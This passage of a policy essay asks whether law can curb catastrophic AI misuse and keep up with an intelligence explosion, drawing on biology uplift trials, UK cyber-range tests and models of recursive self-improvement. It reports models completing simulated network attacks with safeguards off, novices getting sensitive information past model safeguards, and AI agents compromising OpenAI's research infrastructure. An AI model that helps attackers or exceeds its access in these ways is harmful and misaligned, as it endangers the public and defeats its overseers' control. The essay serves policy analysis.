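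Commercial flight is the example closest to Amodei's proposal. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no large US passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person. But the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also certified the Boeing 737 MAX, after delegating much of the work to Boeing's own employees. Two crashes of that airplane, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Even a good agency is at risk of capture by the industry it regulates, although the FAA and its foreign counterparts did ground the airplane, and Congress tightened the law.

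Aviation became safe largely by learning from crashes, but a loss of control over AI may not leave most of the world alive to learn from it. Near misses can partly substitute for crashes as a source of lessons. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system for pilots and controllers to report them, and those who report usually gain protection from penalties for unintentional violations. The American AI laws define a critical safety incident more narrowly, as an event that has already harmed someone, except for deception that materially raises catastrophic risk. Legislatures could add near misses to these definitions, and New York's new office may be able to require at least some such reports under its own rulemaking power.

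## Whether regulation can prevent catastrophic misuse

Of the four routes to catastrophe, misuse looks most like ordinary crime. Governments already try, with a good deal of success, to keep explosives, pathogens and plutonium away from people who would kill with them. Whether the same approach works for AI depends on how much AI can help someone carry out an attack, and on whether anyone can keep that help from attackers.

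### What counts as misuse

Misuse requires a person who intends the harm. A terrorist group that makes a pathogen with a model's help and then releases it is misusing the model. If a vaccine laboratory makes the same pathogen with the model's help and it leaks, that is an accident, because nobody intended the harm. If an AI system arranges the release in defiance of its operators, that is loss of control. Some cases begin as misuse and then change category. For example, a criminal might send an AI agent to extort money from one hospital, and the agent might disable hundreds that he never meant to target.

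Few kinds of AI misuse could threaten humanity's survival. The usual example is an engineered pandemic, because a pathogen keeps spreading after it is released. A cyberattack is a less convincing example. It could cut off power or water to millions of people, but the survivors could rebuild unless the attack somehow set off a nuclear war. Evidence on hacking is still useful, because AI has advanced further in hacking than in laboratory work and it is easier to see there whether restrictions work.

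### What an attacker needs, and which policies can deny it

To carry out a catastrophic attack, a person must intend to do it, have access to a capable model, and have enough skill to act on its advice. The attacker also needs physical materials or, for a cyberattack, a digital target within reach. The defenses must also be weak enough for the attack to succeed.

Police and intelligence agencies work to prevent catastrophic misuse mostly by finding the people who intend it. The threat of prison does little to deter someone who is ready to die.

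AI regulation works mainly by controlling who can use a model and for what. A developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, run separate programs called classifiers that block suspicious requests and answers, and close the accounts of people who keep trying. It can also check who its customers are. Since October 2026, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's most capable models, with fewer blocks on hacking-related work (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). The American state laws leave such measures largely up to the company.

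Skill is much harder to regulate. Textbooks and research papers are public, universities teach the relevant techniques to people who will use them to cure diseases, and no democracy is likely to require a license to study biology. Materials are easier to control, and the most important safeguard against biological attacks is screening orders for synthetic DNA.

Policy can also strengthen defenses by paying for vaccines, better ventilation and more secure computers. The quality of these defenses varies widely. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes attacks that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency staged on a water facility and a government organization. The agency's team got into both, but the water facility quickly isolated the intruders, while the government organization failed to act on its own security alerts. Britain's National Cyber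 Security Centre warned in its *Cyber chief* statement that years of "tech on the cheap" had left British organizations exposed, and it expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

### The optimistic argument

Optimists point out that an attacker needs several things at once, including intent, expertise and a laboratory. Someone who wants to kill millions can't do it without a laboratory, and virologists who have one almost never want to. Optimists conclude that the law only has to keep one requirement out of nearly every attacker's reach. This assumes that AI will not meanwhile make the other requirements so easy to meet that the gain disappears.

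The historical record partly supports this argument. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and a wish to bring about the apocalypse, but its biological weapons program in the 1990s still failed. It turned to a chemical weapon and killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. But some people do have both the intent and the skill. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefense laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei worries that AI will make this combination more common by giving a disturbed loner the abilities of a trained virologist.

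Some invented numbers show how the pieces interact. Suppose that 1,000 people in the world want to carry out a biological attack in a given year. Each has a 2% chance of acquiring the skill, those who do have a 10% chance of getting the materials, and those who get that far have a 5% chance of beating the defenses. The expected number of successful attacks a year is

$$1000 \times 0.02 \times 0.10 \times 0.05 = 0.1$$

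or one every ten years. A law that cuts the chance of getting materials from 10% to 2% lowers the rate to one every fifty years, which is a very good result for one law. If AI then raises the chance of acquiring the skill from 2% to 10%, the rate goes back to one every ten years. The calculation also flatters the law a little, because it treats attackers as alike. A screening rule stops careless people first, and the ones who get past it are likely to be the ones who are also good in a laboratory.

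### How much AI helps a novice in a laboratory

The best evidence on skill comes from a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, without safety classifiers, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Nobody gave them a protocol or told them which supplies to use.

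Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps monitored. However, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because it is easier to learn a hand movement by watching it than by reading about it.

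This is good news for the optimists, but the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because the real rates were so low, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The tasks were also easier than a real project, since participants did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or join the steps together. On the other hand, the models were about a year and a half old by December 2026, and some of their worst mistakes were in choosing DNA sequences, where newer specialized tools do much better. It is also a little alarming that five people managed the core tasks in eight weeks with only the internet, so the skill barrier evidently keeps out most novices but not all.

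*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a much larger effect on computer-based work. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. About 90% of the novices with AI had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Together, the two studies suggest that AI has removed much of the knowledge barrier but rather little of the barrier posed by manual skill. That second barrier would shrink if automated laboratories took orders from anyone who could pay.

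Experts can already do more with AI. In 2025 Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues used AI models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the roughly 300 designs worked. They had excluded viruses that infect humans from the training data of the models they started from. A law could require other developers to take the same precaution, though someone with a model's weights and the missing data could try to train the model on it.

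### Screening orders for DNA

Someone who wants to build a virus from its sequence will usually have to buy synthetic DNA. Suppliers that screen orders compare each one with a list of dangerous sequences, check the customer's identity, and refuse or investigate suspicious orders. Screening works regardless of which AI model the customer used, and also against a skilled attacker who used none. It therefore supports the optimistic argument better than any rule about AI models does.

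The law has made poor use of DNA synthesis screening. A US framework issued in 2024 required only buyers spending federal research money to use suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise the framework within 90 days and to propose a way of covering other buyers, but they missed the deadline. The gap is serious. In 2024 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt reported that they had ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and that 36 sent them without breaking any law.

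AI also makes the list of dangerous sequences less reliable, because it can design proteins that do the same damage as a known toxin but have different sequences. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, found that many such designs got past the screening software that suppliers use. They worked with the software's makers to fix it, and the updated software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. Cooperation among a few firms was enough for that fix, but only a law can make unwilling suppliers screen. The law could cover every supplier and every maker of desktop DNA printers, and officials could place test orders to check compliance. This would cost little compared with almost anything else governments might do about AGI.

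### Hacking, where the skill barrier is falling fastest

A hacker doesn't need to order any materials, and AI has already replaced much of the skill hacking requires. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on simulated company networks. In April 2026 it found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the network as having stronger security controls than earlier ones and, unlike them, no deliberate weakness for the model to find.

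OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at a UK cyber test. The newer GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, less than half of what GPT-6 Astra needed. The models received only a goal and did original security research to reach it.

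Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists several ways the test was made easier for the models. No human defenders were watching the network, one of the standard Windows protections was off, and a router fault gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The models also ran without their usual safeguards, so the result shows what they can do rather than what a paying customer could get from them. Real targets can be harder too. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a test on real software and hardware by an outside security company, the model solved 39% of the hard challenges but none in the top tier. Even so, anyone who could get GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards could buy, for $168, work that used to take a team of experts. For hacking, the optimistic argument therefore depends almost entirely on limiting access to such models and defending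 their potential targets.

So far, real attacks have been less sophisticated than the tests. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, which it attributes partly to cheap open models, but the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Ordinary maintenance would probably have stopped many of these attacks, so a law that enforced it would help whatever happened to AI models. But attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can, as an NCSC official argues in Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes the target's computers, whereas a hospital can't let an agent experiment on its own computers.

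### What the restricted release of Mythos achieved

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to roughly 50 partners instead of putting it on general sale, so that they could repair their own software first. By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organizations.

Some of that success may have come from money and effort rather than the model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an outside review of the public evidence, puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting known flaws, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. Its advantage in finding flaws is less clear. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. Mythos Preview found just one minor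 flaw in curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already searched. Whether older models could have done as well matters little for the policy question, because the partners repaired their software before the public could use the model, and they would have had less time to do it after an ordinary release.

But a company can hold back only its own model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete AISI's 32-step attack, and AISI found the two at a similar level, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Epoch AI thinks the version of Mythos Preview that partners received was considerably better than GPT-5.5 at exploiting flaws, so Anthropic's restraint still delayed wider access to that level of capability, though a rule that applied to every developer would have delayed it longer. No law required Anthropic to restrict the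 model, and none would have stopped a less careful company from selling it.

### Models that anyone can download

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Once it is released, the developer can't monitor how people use it, ban users or recall it, and users can often undo its training to refuse harmful requests. Open-weight models therefore lack most of the access controls described above.

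AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months in hacking ability, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It compares the release dates of models with similar scores. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well as a closed model from February 2026 on short tasks and one from November 2025 on simulated networks. Safeguards barely hindered the testers. A long run on a simulated network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with the closed models it matched.

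If the gap holds, a downloadable model with the hacking ability of GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November 2026, would arrive between March and June 2027. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will reproduce the most recent jumps, so such a model may take longer to arrive. AISI also tested only hacking, and the gap in biology could be quite different.

A rule that keeps closed models from dangerous customers therefore buys perhaps half a year in this field. If nothing else changes in that time, the attacks come half a year later and are just as bad. The usual reply, which AISI also makes, is that defenders can use the delay to prepare, because they have the best closed models while attackers wait for a copy. How much this is worth depends on how fast they work. If defenders fix a tenth of the remaining serious flaws each month, the share they have fixed after 4,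 7 and 10 months is

$$1 - 0.9^{4} \approx 34\%, \qquad 1 - 0.9^{7} \approx 52\%, \qquad 1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

The rate is invented, but it shows what defenders lose as the gap shrinks. Software makers are working quickly. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand flaws in a single month. But a patch doesn't protect a computer until its owner installs it, and water companies and hospitals often take years to do so.

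The reply is weaker for biology. Covid-19 vaccines were developed extraordinarily fast, but the first authorizations still came about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and manufacturers needed many more months to supply the world. Improving ventilation in public buildings would take years. A delay of 4 to 7 months is long enough to pass a DNA screening law if a legislature acts quickly, but too short to build most other defenses. Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis concerns technologies for which no one may ever develop adequate defenses.

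Governments could instead restrict the release of open-weight models. They can forbid companies in their own country to publish a model that fails a safety test, but the two open models that AISI evaluated both came from Chinese companies, and no government can recall copies already downloaded. A ban would also take away the benefits of open models, which let hospitals keep patient data on their own machines, let independent researchers study safety, and give customers an alternative to a few powerful firms. A narrower rule would keep most of these benefits by requiring developers to test models for biological and hacking abilities before publishing them and blocking only the few that failed.

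Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that defenses against misuse should mostly be outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from fraud, while the recipient's email system has more information. They are probably right about hacking, since defenders can search their own software for flaws with the same tools attackers will have. In biology, defenses outside the model include DNA screening, which is cheap, but also protecting eight billion people, whose vulnerabilities can't be fixed with a software update. The case for restricting models is therefore strongest in biology, even though the evidence of what AI can do is stronger in hacking.

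### Whether welfare policy reduces the number of attackers

None of the policies discussed so far address the intent to cause harm. Income support and social inclusion might reduce it, if people turn to mass violence because they are poor or excluded. According to NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but will probably make them faster and more efficient. This makes reducing the number of hostile actors more valuable.

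The evidence that poverty causes terrorism is weak. *Education, Poverty and Terrorism* (Alan Krueger and Jitka Malečková, 2003) compared 129 Hezbollah fighters who had died with the Lebanese population they came from. The fighters were slightly less likely to be poor (28% against 33%) and more likely to have attended secondary school. *Poverty, Political Freedom, and the Roots of Terrorism* (Alberto Abadie, 2006) found that poorer countries did not have significantly more terrorism once political freedom and other differences were taken into account.

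Welfare and inclusion as such have somewhat better support. Brian Burgoon (2006) found in *On Welfare and Terror* that countries with higher social spending suffered less terrorism, and James Piazza (2011) found more domestic terrorism in countries whose minorities faced economic discrimination. These are correlations, and peaceful countries may find it easier to build welfare states. Experiments avoid that problem. Benjamin Crost, Joseph Felter and Patrick Johnston (2016) found that conflict fell in Philippine villages randomly assigned to receive cash transfers. In Liberia, Christopher Blattman and colleagues offered therapy, a $200 grant, both or neither to 999 men at high risk of crime and violence. Those who got both were still committing fewer crimes ten years later.

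But insurgents and street criminals are numerous, and many of them are motivated partly by money. People who want to kill most of humanity are extremely rare and probably have other reasons. Aum Shinrikyo recruited graduates of good universities, and a basic income would have done little to draw them away. If welfare policy halved the number of would-be attackers in the earlier example, it would halve the number of attacks, which is a smaller and much less certain gain than the one from DNA screening. No study has measured the effect of welfare on people who want to destroy humanity, because there have been too few of them to compare.

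## Whether lawmaking can keep up with an intelligence explosion

Safeguards against misuse often only delay it, perhaps by half a year in the case of hacking, so their value depends on what governments do during the delay. In an intelligence explosion, AI could change enormously in that time, while a legislature would still need about as long as ever to pass a law.

### Good's argument and a simple model

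Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

In an intelligence explosion, the doubling time of AI progress keeps shrinking because the AI doing the research keeps getting better at it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year, which means it doubles about every 3.6 months. If it still takes 3.6 months to double five years from now, progress will have been very fast but steady. Good's argument for an explosion doesn't account for the possibility that each improvement is harder to find than the last, in which case a better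 researcher could go faster or slower.

A simple model shows what decides this. Let *S* be the quality of AI software, meaning how much it can accomplish with a given amount of computing power, and let *R* be all the research done so far. Suppose that AI does all the research, so that the speed of research is proportional to *S*:

$$S = R^{\,r}, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = kS$$

The number *r* measures the returns to research. Doubling *R* multiplies *S* by 2<sup>r</sup>, so each doubling of *S* takes 2<sup>1/r</sup> times as much research as the one before. But the software is now twice as good and does that research twice as fast, so the time for each doubling changes by a factor of

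$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\,1/r-1}$$

This factor is below 1, and progress accelerates, only if *r* is greater than 1. Here are the months that five doublings would take if the first takes six:

| Doubling | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 4.2 | 6.0 | 8.1 |
| Third | 3.0 | 6.0 | 10.9 |
| Fourth | 2.1 | 6.0 | 14.6 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 6.0 | 19.7 |
| Total | about 17 | 30 | about 59 |

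With *r* = 2, the model breaks down soon afterwards because it implies infinitely many doublings in the first 20.5 months. Something would have to stop the process before then, so the model is a guide only to the early stages.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the first duties on general-purpose models took effect 52 months later, in August 2025. The original proposal had no chapter on such models, and legislators added one during the negotiations. With *r* = 2, software would improve 32-fold in about a third of those 52 months. Even with *r* = 0.7, where each doubling is slower than the last, it would improve more than 16-fold over the full period, so a legislature can fall far behind without an intelligence explosion.

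### Estimates of r, and the limits set by computing power

Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research group Epoch AI, estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. When they measured research effort by the number of published papers, their central estimates were above 1 in all three fields, but the uncertainty was very large.

They also estimated *r* more directly from OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. Its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. If computing counts for two thirds of the research input, the total input grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency rose about threefold a year, which puts *r* slightly below the critical value of 1, whereas the other method puts it above 1.

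These figures leave out AI researchers' need for computers to run experiments on, which better software does not supply. In Ho and Whitfill's baseline case, with a fixed supply of computing power, doubling the quality of the software multiplies the speed of research by only 2<sup>1/3</sup>, an increase of about 26%. Each doubling then takes 2<sup>1/r − 1/3</sup> times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates only if *r* exceeds 3, and all of their estimates are lower. With *r* = 2, the five doublings would take about 38 months instead of 17.

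That is a fairly strong argument against an explosion from software alone, though it has gaps. Companies keep buying more chips, so the supply is not fixed, and better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. Ho and Whitfill also acknowledge that their data are poor. The paper count leaves out ideas that language model research drew on from other fields, which probably makes the estimate of *r* too low. In the argument's favor, some improvements may need experiments nearly as large as a frontier training run, and adding researchers can't make a single training run finish instantly. The model also treats progress mostly as having more AI researchers rather than smarter ones, although Ho and Whitfill note that infinite copies of GPT-2 would have changed little.

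Researchers at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, are more inclined to expect an explosion. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns if AI automates AI research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the chance of an accelerating software loop at roughly even. It adds that there is plenty of room for improvement, since by some measures language models need around 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain does.

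Forethought's case for very fast change does not require *r* to exceed 1. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the research effort of AI systems was growing at least 25-fold a year, as the cost of running a model of a given ability fell about tenfold and the computing power for running models grew about 2.5-fold. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. To fit a century of technological progress into a decade, total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over that decade, or nearly double every year. Even if training runs stop growing and no software loop appears, Forethought expects AI research effort to grow fivefold a year once it matches the human total. Laboratory work and drug trials would hold some fields back, but Forethought still considers a century of progress in a decade more likely than not. Laws on weapons, medicine and surveillance would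 have to keep up with that pace, as would laws on AI.

### How much AI research is already automated

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

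OpenAI's November figures show AI agents improving rapidly. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed, so part of the improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. Performance also varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

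Choosing what to work on is harder to automate. In OpenAI's September figures, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what agents wrote, and people still decided which ideas and results to pursue. In interviews for the November report, which The Rundown AI summarizes, researchers said the agents were poor at judging which research was worthwhile and complained about "AI slop". They said people had come up with the ideas sampled from the work on GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI's coding agent had contributed key insights to that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

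The remaining human share of the work limits how much AI can speed up research. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the other 10% at their usual speed, research would go only ten times as fast. For research to keep accelerating, AI would have to take over nearly all of the rest, including the judgment. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks.

METR tried to measure the effect on progress itself by spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from continuing for another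 year. But the 1.9 estimate falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the result to mean that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without people, may be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks such extrapolations rest on tidy benchmark tasks. He found that, at an 80% success rate, benchmark trends imply a model can do tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI's records show for real work inside the company.

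Naam is probably right that real research is much messier than a benchmark. But a research agent can be useful even if it succeeds less than 80% of the time, as long as a person can quickly see which attempts worked. METR's result also doesn't settle the most important question here, which is whether research will keep speeding up. An explosion requires that, whereas a single doubling of research speed would give faster but steady progress. One year of faster progress is consistent with both.

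### The argument that law must fail

Pessimists about regulation argue that lawmaking takes years, while an intelligence explosion might take months. The explosion would also happen inside a company, where a new model could spend those months helping to build its successor before anyone outside could use it. By the time legislators had noticed the problem, debated it and voted, the technology they meant to regulate would have been replaced, perhaps by one already beyond control.

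Amodei compares Congress to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings*, and worries that governments' first steps on AI are already at least a year behind. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* explains the danger with a thought experiment in which the technological and political changes of 1925 to 2025 happen in ten years. In this scenario, the Manhattan Project starts three months before the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real crisis, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

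This is dangerous because people would not speed up along with everything else. Elections would be held at the same intervals, and judges would read at the same speed. Governments could use AI to draft rules and analyze evidence, as Forethought recommends, but officials would still have to understand what they were approving.

However, legislatures can move quickly when they have to. In September 2008 the US Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to rescue the banks, and the president signed the law within two weeks. But the bank failures were public. In an intelligence explosion, the crucial evidence might be on one company's servers, and that company might be telling the public that things were going very well.

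A better reply is that a legislature doesn't need to act during the emergency if it has already decided what should happen. American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close. This happened four times in March 2020, and no official had to propose a halt while prices were falling. The pessimists' argument is about how long it takes to write a rule, but applying one can take minutes if someone can measure the trigger and has the power to enforce the result.

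### Rules written in advance

The rules that could apply automatically or at short notice are at very different stages. This was their status in American and EU law in early December 2026:

| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| Duties that begin at a set threshold | In force in California and the EU for training compute; New York and Illinois follow in January 2027 |
| Required tests for automated research | None in the American state laws; proposed by Amodei |
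| Reports on internal use of models | In force in California, as confidential summaries about every three months |
| Limits on the computing power a company may use | None |
| An agency that can act in an emergency | Partly in force in the EU, for models already on the market |

Compute thresholds already trigger duties without a new vote, but better algorithms let equally capable models fall below them, and an intelligence explosion could bring those improvements within months. After five doublings in efficiency, a model that once took 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train would take about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which is below even the European threshold. The European Commission can also designate less compute-intensive models as posing systemic risk, but officials have to decide to do so.

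A threshold could instead depend on how capable a model is. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would adopt common limits and not cross one until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published equivalent figures for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. But he warned that a full system would need to make up for the measure's drawbacks. One drawback is that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which models learn much of what makes them useful for research, so a company could stay within the limit and put its effort into that stage.

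The most relevant trigger would be the speed of AI research itself, but Anthropic's experience is a warning. The company has an early-warning threshold for automated research and judged in August that its models had not crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's public report said AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, while the private version called it plausible that the speed-up was more than twofold. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one indicator in the private version.

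When an estimate is this uncertain, even an honest company with a product to sell can reasonably decide that it hasn't quite reached the limit. A law could require an outside evaluator to make the estimate and apply the trigger to the upper end of the range. With a threshold of 2, METR's central estimate of 1.9 would not activate the trigger, but the upper end of 2.8 would. This rule would cause more false alarms, so the first duties it triggers should be light, such as extra monitoring and a visit from inspectors.

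**Tests for automated research.** Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing includes automated research, which the American state laws do not name in their definitions of catastrophic risk. Examiners could give researchers real projects, with and without the model, and compare how far they get. But the result would depend heavily on which tasks the examiners chose, as the gap between success on training-run checks and on inference code shows. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

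To affect an intelligence explosion, examiners would also have to test the model before the company used it to develop its successor, which could be months before the model's release.

California's confidential summaries on internal use already partly answer the pessimists' claim that everything would happen out of sight, but they aren't frequent enough. In the example with *r* = 2, the fourth doubling of software takes about two months and the fifth takes six weeks, so a summary every three months could describe a model that the company had already replaced. A better rule would require a report within days whenever AI's share of the research crossed a set level, such as 25%, 50% or 75%.

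Companies can produce figures of this kind. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI performs, how they divide their computing power, and how well people oversee AI agents. By Anthropic's own count, Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counted as leading a task if it completed most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude itself provided some of the ratings. OpenAI thinks the law should require companies to publicly track their progress toward self-improving AI.

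For now, disclosure is mostly voluntary. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that information about the technology's risks has come mainly from the companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves. Full publication also has a drawback. Anthropic said it redacted information that could help other developers go faster, and this may well be true. Reporting confidentially to a competent agency, and giving the public headline figures, would avoid most of that problem.

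A legislature could cap the computing power a company may use for AI research once a trigger is reached, and raise the cap as safety improved. Whether this would work depends on who is right about *r*. If experiments need a lot of computing power, as Ho and Whitfill assume in their calculation, fixing the supply would lengthen the 17 months in the example to 38 and stop the acceleration. If AI can find better algorithms with hardly any experiments, an explosion would be fastest and a cap would do much less to slow it.

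OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 shows that a partial limit is easy to get around, even unintentionally. On August 7, after preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, the company restricted the model to more secure computers. Over the following week, the computing power it assigned to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%, but work on other models made up for about 85% of the fall. A cap would therefore have to cover a company's total research computing, including what it rents, or it would mainly shift researchers to other models.

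**Emergency powers.** A standing agency with emergency powers could deal with cases that no one foresaw when writing the triggers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission used such powers in March 1979, when it ordered five reactors to shut down after learning that engineers had underestimated how much stress an earthquake would put on the reactors' pipes. No earthquake or accident had occurred, but the commission could act because the plants needed its license to operate and engineers had to tell it about the fault.

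No agency has comparable power over AI research. The European Commission's powers come too late to give it that kind of control, and New York's new office has no clear authority to stop a training run. The US federal government briefly had better information than it does now. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make companies report on training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including planned ones. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

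A halt to AI training can be quick. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. An agency with the same information could have ordered the same pause. But OpenAI chose when to stop and restart, and a company that feared losing its lead might have chosen differently. Pachocki wants both a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

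A power to halt research could also be abused. A president could use it to punish a company that had criticized him, or to give a friendly company time to catch up. To limit this, the legislature could let the agency stop a training run for at most 30 days, and require written reasons, court review within a week, and another vote for any extension. A mistaken halt would be very expensive for the company, but it could resume training afterwards.

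These safeguards give the legislature a role even in a fast explosion, but it has to pass the law first. SB 53, which covers one state and imposes modest duties, took about a year from introduction to taking effect. If Mowshowitz's extrapolation is right, a similar law introduced in December 2026 and moving at the same pace might take effect just as AI stopped needing people to improve it. If Ho and Whitfill's doubts about computing power are right, there is probably time for several attempts. Legislators can't yet know which view is right, and they lose much less by writing the rules too early than too late.

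## Whether income support and public ownership reduce existential risk

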